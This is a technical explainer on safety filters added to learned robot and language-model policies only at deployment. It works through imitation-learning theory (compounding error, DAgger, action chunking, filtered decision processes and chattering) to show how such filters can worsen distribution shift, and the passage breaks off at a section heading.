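# Safety constraints added only at deployment and how they can compound distribution shift

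## How safety constraints are added in training and at deployment

A safety constraint on a learned system is a rule about what the system may do. For example, a delivery drone must not hit a building, a robot arm must keep clear of the person beside it, and a chatbot must not explain how to make a nerve agent. Engineers can build the constraint into training, so that the system learns to follow it, or they can add a safety filter to the trained system. The filter is a separate component that checks each action the system proposes and passes, changes or blocks it. A deployment-only filter is one that was absent during training. An intervention is any case in which the filter changes or blocks an action.

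Deployment-only filters are practical because one team can build and check the filter while another trains the system, and the same filter can serve several systems. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* that robots which learn from demonstrations need an outside safety mechanism because they cannot guarantee safe behaviour. However, they also note that such mechanisms alter actions in ways that never occurred in training, after which the robots behave unpredictably and do their tasks less well. An intervention may prevent a collision but leave the robot in a situation its training did not cover, and if the robot errs there, the filter intervenes again.

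### Policies, states and distribution shift

Most research on the problem borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The state describes the situation at one moment, such as joint angles and the positions of nearby objects for a robot, or the text so far for a language model. A policy, π(a | s), is the learned rule that chooses an action, or the next piece of text, given the current state. It gives the probability of action a in state s. The environment's rule, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Alternating the two rules produces a trajectory, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes as s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the end of the episode.

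Some policies learn from examples instead of reward. In imitation learning, a person steers the robot by keyboard or joystick while a computer records each state and the person's action, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces those actions. Developers use this method to train many vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Whatever the training method, a policy's performance depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the states that occur in use.

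Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. Two forms matter here. Under covariate shift, the system visits states that were rare or absent in training. In Santana's example, a policy that has learned to steer around obstacles misjudges one turn slightly and ends up in a dead end that no demonstrator entered. Under dynamics mismatch, the states are familiar, but an action no longer has the effect it had in training. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates this form by using two environments with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition dynamics, P. Real shifts seldom change only the dynamics. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) imagine a self-driving car that trained on dry, sunny roads and then drives into a blizzard. The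 tyres grip less, so a normal turn of the wheel can end in a crash, and the snow also changes what the cameras see.

A safety filter can cause both covariate shift and a dynamics mismatch, even when outside conditions such as the weather stay the same. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the covariate shift: the states that occur when the filter is running can be distributed differently from those in the demonstrations, because the actions a robot carries out determine the states it reaches next. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that shows the dynamics mismatch. If φ(s, a) is the action the filter outputs when the policy proposes a in state s, the environment's effective transition rule is P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)), which differs from P(s′ | s, a) wherever the filter intervenes. For example, a full-throttle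 command that moved the robot forward during training may leave it standing still when the filter is on and there is an obstacle ahead.

### Constraints in training

The simplest way to build a constraint into training is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The policy then trains on r(s, a) − βc(s), where r(s, a) is the original reward and c(s) measures how badly state s violates the constraint, with zero meaning no violation. Choosing the weight β is hard. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the policy can still gain reward overall by violating the constraint if β is too small, and can become too cautious to do its job if β is too large.

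Constrained optimisation replaces the fixed penalty with a limit, so the policy must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within that limit. Primal-dual methods do this by adjusting the penalty weight during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit, though searching for the weight and policy together tends to be unstable. Primal methods alternate between updates that improve the reward and updates that reduce violations. The limit applies to an average, and Oh and colleagues object that a policy can meet it and still fail catastrophically on a particular run. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes both penalties and constrained optimisation as soft constraints, meaning that the policy may act unsafely while it learns and usually becomes safer with enough training, but never has a formal guarantee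 of safety. Unlike most filters, however, these methods don't need an explicit model of the environment.

In imitation learning, the constraint can come from the training data. Operators demonstrate only safe behaviour, or discard recordings in which something went wrong, and the policy learns the constraint as part of the behaviour it copies. But careful demonstrations can leave few examples in the region where a filter will later intervene. If operators always stay well clear of walls, for instance, the data contains no examples of what to do right beside one.

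Developers usually add safety constraints to a language model by fine-tuning it. They take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests, or they reward the answers that human raters or another model prefer. The constraint is then stored in the model's weights along with everything else it has learned, and it may fail on a request unlike any in the fine-tuning data.

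### Constraints at deployment

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways a filter can prevent unsafe actions. Action replacement substitutes a safe action for the proposed one. The substitute may be a random choice among the safe actions or the output of a failsafe controller. Action projection finds the safe action closest to the proposed one, so a steering command of 30 degrees might become 22. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If a policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a mask removes the first, the policy chooses between the other two with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

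A fourth method is to stop. Goel and colleagues study policies that halt when their training data no longer support a confident choice, as when the car in the blizzard pulls over. This works only where there is a safe way to stop, which for a car means braking and for a drone means landing. A fifth method, common with language models, checks the finished answer rather than constraining the individual steps. A classifier, a second model that sorts text into categories, examines the answer, and the service then releases or withholds it.

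The other difference is how a filter works out which actions are safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for intervening. The monitor must check more than whether the system is safe now. A car heading towards a barrier one metre away at high speed has not yet crashed, but it can no longer brake or steer in time to avoid the crash.

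Reachability analysis computes, for every state, the largest margin from failure that the system can maintain if it steers as well as possible from then on. States with a margin of zero or more make up the largest possible safe set. Wang and colleagues compute this set for a small vehicle on a race track and find that it shrinks inward from the track's edges as speed rises. Their reachability filter lets the policy act freely until the vehicle reaches the boundary of the set, then switches to the fallback. This restricts the policy as little as possible, but it can make the vehicle jerk back and forth if the policy keeps driving toward the boundary.

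A control barrier function gives a gentler correction. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside a chosen safe set and zero at its boundary. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as the state nears the boundary. At each moment, the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one among those that respect the limit. There is no general method for finding a suitable h, and a valid one may enclose a smaller safe set than reachability analysis would.

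Predictive filters do more of their computation while the system runs. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes them as simulating several steps ahead at every decision to find a sequence of actions that ends in a region already known to be safe. If such a sequence can begin with the proposed action, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter looks for the smallest change to the action that makes such a sequence possible.

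A filter derived from a formal specification is called a shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a drone on a grid of city blocks, where wind can push the drone sideways. An algorithm first marks the cells that contain buildings. It then marks every cell from which the wind could force the drone into a marked cell, whatever the drone does, and repeats this step until there are no new cells to mark. The shield allows only actions that keep the drone out of the marked cells. A post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the policy chooses it, while a pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, which amounts to masking.

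In every family, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If the drone's map lacks a building, the shield will not steer the drone around it. There may also be no safe action to project onto, and the designer must then decide what happens instead. Zhang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to minimise harm in that situation. When pushed hard, it gives up its balance and falls away from the person next to it.

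### A robot approaching a wall

One dimension is enough to show a control barrier function at work. A robot at position x, in metres, drives towards a wall at x = 1, and the policy sets its speed u directly, in metres per second. Take h = 1 − x, the distance left. Since h falls at the rate u, a limit on how fast h may fall is a limit on speed, and here the filter enforces

u ≤ 2h = 2(1 − x).

Suppose the policy always commands u = 1. At x = 0.2, the remaining distance to the wall is 0.8 and the limit is 1.6, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. At x = 0.9, the remaining distance is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, so the filter cuts the command from 1 to 0.2. The filter starts to intervene just past x = 0.5, where the limit equals 1. From there the robot slows continuously, and the remaining distance halves about every 0.35 seconds but never reaches zero. The robot takes 0.8 seconds to move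 from 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 0.4 seconds without the filter.

Suppose that the policy trained in a room without the wall, and that its sensors report speed as well as position. At x = 0.9 the command u = 1 produces a speed of 0.2, which is dynamics mismatch. The next sensor reading combines a position of 0.9 with a speed of 0.2, a pair that never occurred in training, which is covariate shift. Suppose also that the policy has learned to lower an arm 0.4 seconds after the halfway mark, when the robot was at 0.9 in training. The robot is now at about 0.78, so the arm comes down in the wrong place even though the filter has worked correctly throughout.

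### Filters in a loop and filters on a final output

A safety constraint added only at deployment can compound distribution shift through feedback. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observe that a policy's predictions affect its own later inputs, which breaks the usual machine learning assumption that inputs are independent. This leads to compounding error, in which each mistake makes later mistakes more likely. A filter that acts inside this loop changes the next state and therefore the next decision. Whether this causes harm depends on whether the policy recovers after an intervention by returning to familiar states and making useful progress.

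A filter on a single, final output cannot compound distribution shift in this way. If a classifier withholds a finished answer and the exchange ends there, the model makes no further decisions that the filter could affect. The user may lose a good answer, but that error does not lead to others.

For language models, whether a filter is part of a feedback loop depends on where it is applied. A mask on individual pieces of text is inside a loop because each piece becomes part of the state for the next. A classifier on whole answers is also part of a loop if the conversation continues and the refusal stays in the text that the model reads. The loop can also include a person if the filter edits text to change what they do later. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) imagines a dialogue in which an assistant's advice could lead to a microwave accident, so a filter changes the assistant's wording in advance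 to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

### Three possible causes of failure

When a system does worse with a filter than without one, the constraint itself may be responsible, so the filter's presence alone does not explain the drop. If the robot's target lies at x = 1.2, behind the wall, no policy that respects the constraint will reach it, and the lost performance is a result of requiring safety.

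The filter itself may also be poor. Suppose the target is a button on the wall at x = 1. The constraint allows the robot to touch the wall, but under the rule u ≤ 2h it never arrives, so the filter is too strict for the task. The same rule can be too lax if the filter doesn't recalculate often enough. With one update per second, a speed of 0.2 at x = 0.9 carries the robot to 1.1, through the wall. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) shows one way to isolate such faults. It gave a filter for vision-language-action models an exact simulator, which ruled out prediction errors, and safety rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight pairings of policy and benchmark. A further test added errors to the object positions that the filter read.

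The remaining possibility is that the policy was unprepared for the filter. The target is at x = 0.9, the constraint permits it, and the filter works, but the arm still comes down at 0.78. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that engineers typically design controllers without the filter in mind, and that such controllers may repeatedly push against a constraint while the filter stops them. Zhang and colleagues add that the smallest correction at one moment need not be the best one for the whole task, so a fixed policy can end up with a worse result than the constraint requires. Separating this cause from the others requires comparing policies that differ only in their training, under the same constraint and filter.

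## Why one correction can lead to further errors

The theory of what happens after an intervention comes from imitation learning, where the policy's own mistake first takes the system off course. In this theory, how much such mistakes harm performance depends on the length of the task and how easily the system recovers.

### The first mistake and the steps after it

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that when a policy learns only from recorded demonstrations, its performance guarantee worsens with the square of the number of steps.

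Suppose a task lasts T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. An expert demonstrates it, and a policy learns to copy the expert. In the states the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action with average probability ε. Write J(π) for the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) for the expert's. In the form that Ross and colleagues give, the result is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT².

The proof is based on when the policy makes its first mistake. Until then, the policy has acted exactly as the expert would, so it is still in the expert's states and the training error rate still applies. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate at that step. After the mistake, the training error rate no longer limits how often the policy errs, so in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at step t and every later step, for a total of T − t + 1. The expected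 extra loss is at most the sum of ε_t(T − t + 1) over all t. This sum is at most εT², because the ε_t add up to εT over the T steps where the first mistake could happen, and that mistake can affect at most T steps.

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 50.5. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected extra cost would be at most 1.

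Real tasks can be much kinder than this worst case, but no better bound holds for all of them. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. When the program receives the correct previous item as input, it errs with probability ε. When it has to use its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes over T items is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2.

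This formula describes a sequence in which one slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip reverses the error. With a 1% chance of a slip at each item (ε = 0.01) and 100 items (T = 100), it gives about 29 mistakes, compared with 1 for a program that always receives the correct previous item.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not teach a controller to recover from errors. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off at any point. Adding laps by a human driver did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and taught the controller little about getting back from the edge. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learned controller sometimes ended up pressed against the obstacle and stayed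 there, because no demonstration had started from that position. A safety filter that stops a robot beside a wall can likewise leave it stuck in a position that its demonstrations did not cover.

### DAgger and the role of recovery

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers first train a policy on recordings of the expert performing the task. The policy then takes control, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state the policy reaches. The developers add these states and actions to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat the cycle. At the end, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

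The expert can also take over for a random share of the steps in the early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise fill the dataset with useless states. In the Mario experiment, where stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 long, the average distance travelled was 2,980 when the expert gave no help after the first round and 3,030 when the expert's share was halved each round. Without the extra help, the data probably contained too many examples of Mario stuck in one place.

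The improved guarantee uses a different error rate. Let ε now be the probability of disagreeing with the expert in the states that the learned policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Suppose the learned policy controls the first t of T steps and the expert controls the rest. Raising t by one transfers a single decision from the expert to the policy, in a state the policy has reached by itself. This adds no loss if the two agree, and at most u if they don't. Going from t = 0 to t = T takes T such changes, and the average probability of disagreement is ε, so the policy's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

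How fast the extra cost grows with T now depends on u. If the expert can get back within a few steps to roughly where it would have been anyway, u is a small constant, the extra cost grows in proportion to εT, and DAgger can teach the policy to recover. If a wrong action does lasting damage, DAgger cannot teach the policy to undo it, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to εT².

The formal guarantee needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, a well-behaved loss function, and a policy that can fit all the collected data with a small error. In practice, DAgger needed fewer rounds than that might suggest. The kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15, whereas with a rival method from Ross and Bagnell's paper it still fell about twice a lap after 20. Errors compound less when a policy's output makes up only a small part of its next input, so the gain was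 smaller in a handwriting task, where the only input the program influenced was its guess at the previous letter. DAgger raised accuracy there from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent of characters.

However, DAgger may still miss the states that a deployment-only filter produces, because it collects the states that the policy reaches during training, when the filter is off.

### The same argument with a filter

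The calculation below replaces the policy's first mistake with a filter's intervention. Its numbers are chosen for convenience and do not describe any real system.

Suppose that at each step a filter intervenes with probability δ, and that each intervention moves the policy off the states it trained on. If the policy never recovers, the chance that it is still on familiar states after t steps is (1 − δ)^t. The expected number of steps spent off them is the sum of 1 − (1 − δ)^t for t from 1 to T, which equals

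T − (1 − δ)[1 − (1 − δ)^T]/δ.

With δ = 0.01 and T = 100, (1 − δ)^T is 0.366, so the result is 100 − 0.99 × 0.634/0.01, or about 37 steps.

Now let the policy recover with probability r = 0.2 at each step it spends off the familiar states. If q_t is the chance of being off them after t steps, then

q_t = (1 − r)q_(t−1) + δ(1 − q_(t−1)).

The first term covers a policy that was already off them and failed to recover, and the second covers a new intervention. Starting from q_0 = 0, the solution is

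q_t = [δ/(δ + r)] × [1 − (1 − δ − r)^t].

This probability levels off at 0.01/0.21, or about 0.048. Its sum over 100 steps is 4.6, so the policy spends about 5 steps off its training states on average, instead of 37. The difference is larger for longer tasks.

| Steps in the task | Expected steps off familiar states, no recovery | Expected steps off familiar states, recovery probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
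| 50 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 114.3 | 9.3 |

Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps triples the time spent in unfamiliar states if the policy can't recover, but only doubles it if the policy can. The bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of DAgger show the same two patterns. Growth without recovery must eventually slow, though, because the policy can't spend more steps off course than the task contains.

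So far the rate of intervention has stayed constant. But a policy in unfamiliar states is likely to propose more unsafe actions, so the filter will intervene more often. Suppose it intervenes with probability 0.5 at each step in unfamiliar states, and that an intervention cancels any recovery at that step. The recovery probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Over 100 steps, the policy spends about 8 steps in unfamiliar states, and the expected number of interventions rises from about 1 to about 5. If the filter intervenes with probability 0.9 instead, the recovery probability falls to 0.02. The policy then spends about 23 steps in unfamiliar states and the filter intervenes about 21 times, even though the rate in familiar states is still 0.01.

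A policy that generalises well may act sensibly in states it has never seen, so time spent in unfamiliar states does not necessarily produce errors. The illustration shows how much time the policy spends at risk of error, but only an experiment can measure how much error follows.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

The εT² bound limits how much performance can suffer at a given error rate. It doesn't predict how small the error rate will be after training on a certain number of demonstrations. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra showed that with a suitable loss function, the length of the task may have no adverse effect at all. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result and examine where it no longer holds.

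This loss is the logarithmic loss, which developers already use to train language models to predict the next piece of text. At each step, it equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. The sum of these values over a demonstration measures how probable the policy makes the expert's entire sequence of actions, so minimising it fits whole sequences as well as single steps.

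Let D be the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here between the sequences that the policy produces and those that the expert produces. If training chooses among N candidate policies using n demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − η,

D² ≤ 2 ln(N/η)/n.

The bound does not depend on the sequence length T. For a million candidates, a thousand demonstrations and η = 0.05, D² is at most 0.034 and D is at most 0.18. If each complete sequence receives a score between 0 and 1, the policy's expected score is at most 0.18 below the expert's, whether the sequence has 100 steps or 10,000.

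This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. A longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from, so the error at each step can shrink as the task grows. For this to happen, the policy must use the same learned parameters at every step, since otherwise a longer task would also mean more to learn, and the candidate policies must include the expert's own.

The last condition often fails. A robot may see only the current camera image when the demonstrator relied on memory, or a small language model may be trying to copy a larger one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors can then compound again. In their example, some candidate lies within a squared distance e² of the expert whatever the task length T, but minimizing the logarithmic loss selects a candidate whose squared distance grows in proportion to e²T until it reaches a constant. A known statistical method can avoid this using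 the same demonstrations, but it requires an impractical amount of computation. In the worst case, no training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including those used by interactive methods, can avoid a factor proportional to T.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee compares the policy with the expert only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Adding a filter afterwards changes the sequences, so a small D in the old environment no longer limits the loss in the new one.

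### Continuous actions and stability

The results so far depend on a policy being able to match the expert's action exactly. That is reasonable when the action is a word or a chess move, but not when it is a steering angle, because even a good copy may be off by a hundredth of a degree at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner can approximate a function to within about 1/n from n examples, yet its expected rate of inexact answers is 1. With ε = 1, the older bound becomes T², which is too large to be useful.

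What matters instead is how a small difference develops, and control theory describes this with the idea of stability. Start two copies of a system in slightly different states and send them slightly different commands. In the strong sense used here, the system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that the gap between the copies after t steps is at most

Cρ^t × (initial gap) + the sum over k of Cρ^(t−k) × (difference in commands at step k).

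Every past difference thus fades by a factor of ρ per step.

Two copies of a robot start 10 centimetres apart on a straight track and receive the same commands. If each command sets the robot's speed, the copies stay 10 centimetres apart, so the system isn't stable. If each command instead sets a target position, and the motors cover half the remaining distance at each step, the gap shrinks to 5 centimetres, then 2.5, and is below a millimetre after seven steps. Engineers call a system open-loop stable if such gaps shrink towards zero when both copies receive the same commands regardless of their states. It is closed-loop stable under a policy if the gaps shrink towards zero when the policy chooses each copy's commands based on its state.

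Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation can be unsafe even in a system that is stable in both senses, with a smooth and predictable expert. They construct a family of such problems in which a learner can achieve a small error on the expert's states. On at least one of these problems, however, any simple policy incurs a cost over T steps of at least a constant times 1.05^T times that error, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A simple policy here is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with random noise whose spread does not depend on the state. The theorem covers every way of learning from the demonstrations alone, including offline reinforcement learning with a known reward.

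A one-dimensional example gives the idea. Let the state change according to

x_(t+1) = 1.1·s·x_t + u_t,

where u_t is the command and s is either +1 or −1. The policy's job is to keep x near zero, but it doesn't know s. Close to zero, any smooth policy that does nothing at x = 0 behaves like u = kx for some number k, so each step multiplies x by k + 1.1 or by k − 1.1. Choosing k = −1.1 cancels the error perfectly if s = +1 and multiplies it by −2.2 if s = −1. No choice of k keeps both factors below 1.1 in size. After 50 steps, an initial error has grown at least 117-fold in one of the two cases.

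This small system drifts away if left alone, but the proof uses two-dimensional systems that settle by themselves, with demonstrations that move in only one of the two directions. Copying the expert in that direction removes an interaction that had kept the other direction stable. In one version of the system, the policy must then push back in the direction that no demonstration covered, but in the other version the same push causes instability. The demonstrations look identical in both versions, so the learner cannot determine from them which push is right. A learner given the system's dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

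In simulations of the hard case, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in use rose. Random commands did better than any learned policy because the system was stable and random errors faded. Low imitation error is therefore weak evidence that a policy will behave well after something displaces it.

More complicated policies can avoid the failure in this construction. In the one-dimensional example, a policy that alternates between u = −1.1x and u = +1.1x reaches zero within two steps whatever the value of s. A policy with memory can compute s by comparing its last command with the result. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without the expert's control and the problem has enough dimensions, the cost can grow as 2^T times the training error for any learning method and any kind of policy.

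Better coverage can keep errors from compounding. If the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region and the expert keeps the system stable, the total error of ordinary imitation grows only in proportion to the horizon T. The negative results all establish that hard problems exist, but not how common such problems are among real robots.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two practices that were already common in robotics and that change the result.

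With action chunking, a policy observes the state, outputs a sequence of actions, and carries out several of them before observing the state again. Frequent feedback from an imperfect policy can amplify an error at every step. During a chunk, the policy does not react to the error, so an open-loop stable system has time to reduce it. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the total squared deviation from the expert is at most the training error times a constant that does not depend on T. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with quantities such as the policy's sensitivity to the state. The proof assumes that the system is open-loop stable and that the chunks are what a policy would produce in some stable model of the system, though that model need not be accurate.

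The robot must carry out the chunk to get this protection. Predicting ten actions but looking again after the first gives none. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting further ahead had a smaller effect. A low-level controller tracked the target positions sent to that robot, so the system was stable in the same way as the position-controlled robot on the track. On a simulated running robot without that stability, chunking performed very badly.

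For unstable systems, the training data have to change. In exploratory data collection, the expert chooses an action, and the system adds random noise before carrying it out but records the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the data also show how the expert brings it back. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with an equal mix of noisy and ordinary demonstrations, the total squared deviation is at most a constant times T/σ² times the training error on the mix, where T is the number of steps and σ is the size of the noise. This bound grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially. The result requires that the expert keep the system stable, that the system and the policies be smooth, and that σ not be too large.

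Performance on the running robot collapsed at high noise levels when the recorded data contained the noisy actions instead of the intended ones. When it contained the intended actions, noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger, although the expert never saw the learned policy in operation. Broader data can therefore include examples of recovery before anyone knows which mistakes the policy will make.

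A filter can interfere with both action chunking and noisy demonstrations. If it changes the third action in a chunk of ten, the remaining seven still follow the original plan, and the policy doesn't use new observations until the chunk ends. The resulting gap between the planned and actual states fades in a stable system once the filter stops intervening, but it may grow in an unstable one. Noisy demonstrations help only if the noise takes the robot to the kinds of states that the filter produces.

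### How a filter's correction differs from an imitation error

None of these theorems includes a filter. They bound the extra cost of a policy that copies an expert imperfectly, and the bounds shrink as the copy improves. For a perfect copy, the bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of DAgger are zero. But if the expert never worked with the filter, even a perfect copy can propose an action that the filter rejects. The policy is then in an unfamiliar state, although it has made no imitation error.

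The corrections can also be large. An imitation error in a well-trained robot might be a few per cent of the command, whereas the filter in the earlier wall example cut the speed from 1 to 0.2 metres per second. More training data would reduce the imitation error but not the correction. The proof for noisy demonstrations covers only states close to the expert's path, and a correction of that size may take the robot well outside them. A filter that switches on suddenly at a boundary also breaks the assumption that the system responds smoothly to commands.

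Interventions cluster in certain parts of a task, although the constant δ in the illustration implies that they are spread evenly. A filter may do nothing while a robot crosses an empty room, then intervene at every step as it reaches for a cup beside a wall. The average intervention rate would be low, but the interventions would occur where the policy needs to be precise.

An imitation error may carry a robot towards danger, whereas a working safety filter moves it towards safety. If the demonstrators kept well clear of walls, a filter that steers the robot away from a wall may also help it recover by returning it to familiar states. As long as the filter works, compounding errors should lead to lost time or an unfinished task, not a collision.

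A filter that only stops the robot is more of a problem, because a policy that has no memory and always gives the same command in the same state will keep repeating the blocked command. Until something else in the scene moves, its recovery probability is zero, however accurately it learned from the expert.

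## What changes when the filter is part of the training environment

If the filter runs during training, a policy that learns by trial and error can learn to stop repeating blocked commands, because they waste time and lower the reward. The policy also experiences the states that the filter produces, which DAgger misses if it runs without the filter. Oh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a policy that trains and operates with the same filter can do as well as any policy that respects the constraint.

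### The filtered decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition rule P, a reward r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ. Oh and colleagues add a set of failure states, which the system must avoid with certainty.

Reachability analysis computes the maximal safe set, which is the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system forever without failure, however chance events turn out. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in this set. A perfect filter φ leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces each unsafe action with a safe one. The definition does not specify which safe action to substitute, so even a perfect filter may output one that is useless for the task.

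The filtered decision process is the same task with the filter built into the environment. The transition rule becomes P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and the reward becomes r(s, φ(s, a)), so the reward depends on the action the system executes rather than the one the policy proposes. The policy needs no separate description of the filter because it learns the filter's effects during training, just as it learns other dynamics such as wheel grip.

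The theorem has three parts:

1. **Safe learning.** If every training episode starts in the maximal safe set, the system never leaves it, whatever the policy proposes.
2. **Convergence.** A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one, provided that its usual requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold.
3. **Optimality.** If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve in the original process.

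The proof of optimality compares two equations. The best return from state s, written V(s), satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where E is the average over possible next states. In the original process, the maximum covers only the safe actions. In the filtered process it covers every proposal, with φ(s, a) replacing a. But the outputs of a perfect filter are exactly the safe actions, because it never outputs an unsafe one and it passes every safe one unchanged. Both maxima therefore cover the same options, and the equations are identical. Since each has only one bounded solution, the best returns are equal. A trained policy also takes the same actions and earns the same rewards through the filter in use as it did in training, so its shortfall ε does not change.

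### A corridor with two routes

Suppose a robot must cross a building to reach a goal that gives a reward of 1, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. The short route takes 5 steps and goes through a door into a room where people are working. The long route takes 9 steps and avoids them. The reward doesn't depend on whether the robot avoids the people, so a policy trained without a filter takes the short route and gets a discounted return of 0.95⁵, or about 0.774.

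Engineers now add a filter that counts the doorway as a failure state and holds the robot in place when it tries to enter. The robot walks two steps to the door and keeps commanding "forward" without moving. It never reaches the goal and earns 0, although the filter is perfect by the definition above.

A policy trained with the filter in place may also begin by trying the door. From there, the quickest permitted way to the goal takes 11 steps, two back to the start and nine along the long route, and is worth 0.569. Trying the door again first would reduce this to 0.540, so the policy learns to turn back. From the start, going to the door and back before taking the long route takes 13 steps and is worth 0.513, while taking the long route directly is worth 0.95⁹, or 0.630. The policy therefore settles on going directly, which earns the most that any safe policy can.

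The constraint thus causes a loss of 0.144, from 0.774 to 0.630. Adding the filter only at deployment causes a further loss of 0.630 because the policy was not trained with it. The theorem does not cover this second loss, since it applies only to policies that are close to optimal in the filtered process, and the unfiltered policy was optimal in a different process.

The robot had stood in front of that door many times in training, so every state was familiar. Only the effect of "forward" had changed. This is dynamics mismatch without covariate shift, and more practice in the unfiltered corridor would not fix it.

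### Chattering

If the filter pushed the robot back one step instead of holding it in place, the robot would repeatedly walk up to the door and get pushed back. Engineers call this chattering. The system oscillates near the boundary because the policy keeps choosing actions that the filter blocks.

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) explains why standard predictive filters are prone to chattering, or rapid back-and-forth corrections. Such a filter minimises the change to the next action only, so it can let the system get very close to the safety boundary before making a large correction. Once the system has moved back, the policy's command is safe again, so the filter allows it and the cycle repeats. These rapid reversals can cause a violation because the filter's guarantee depends on a limit on its model's error, and that limit may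 not hold for changes faster than any the engineers tested. One remedy is to simulate what the policy will propose over several steps and minimise the corrections to all of them, which makes the filter intervene earlier.

Chattering can also start when the task conflicts with the constraint. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) studied policies that make a humanoid robot follow a reference motion. In one test, the reference moved the robot's hand into a ball that the filter was meant to keep it away from. When the filter held the hand back, the policy responded to the resulting gap from the reference by reaching forward again. The robot oscillated violently and knocked the ball away.

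In a simulated scene, the filter made a correction to protect the torso, which disturbed the robot's balance. The robot then bent sharply forward and raised a knee, neither of which it did without the filter. While it was still regaining its posture, its hand triggered a second constraint, and the filter's new correction interfered with the recovery. About two seconds later, the robot was more upright but still away from its reference.

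### What the theorem assumes

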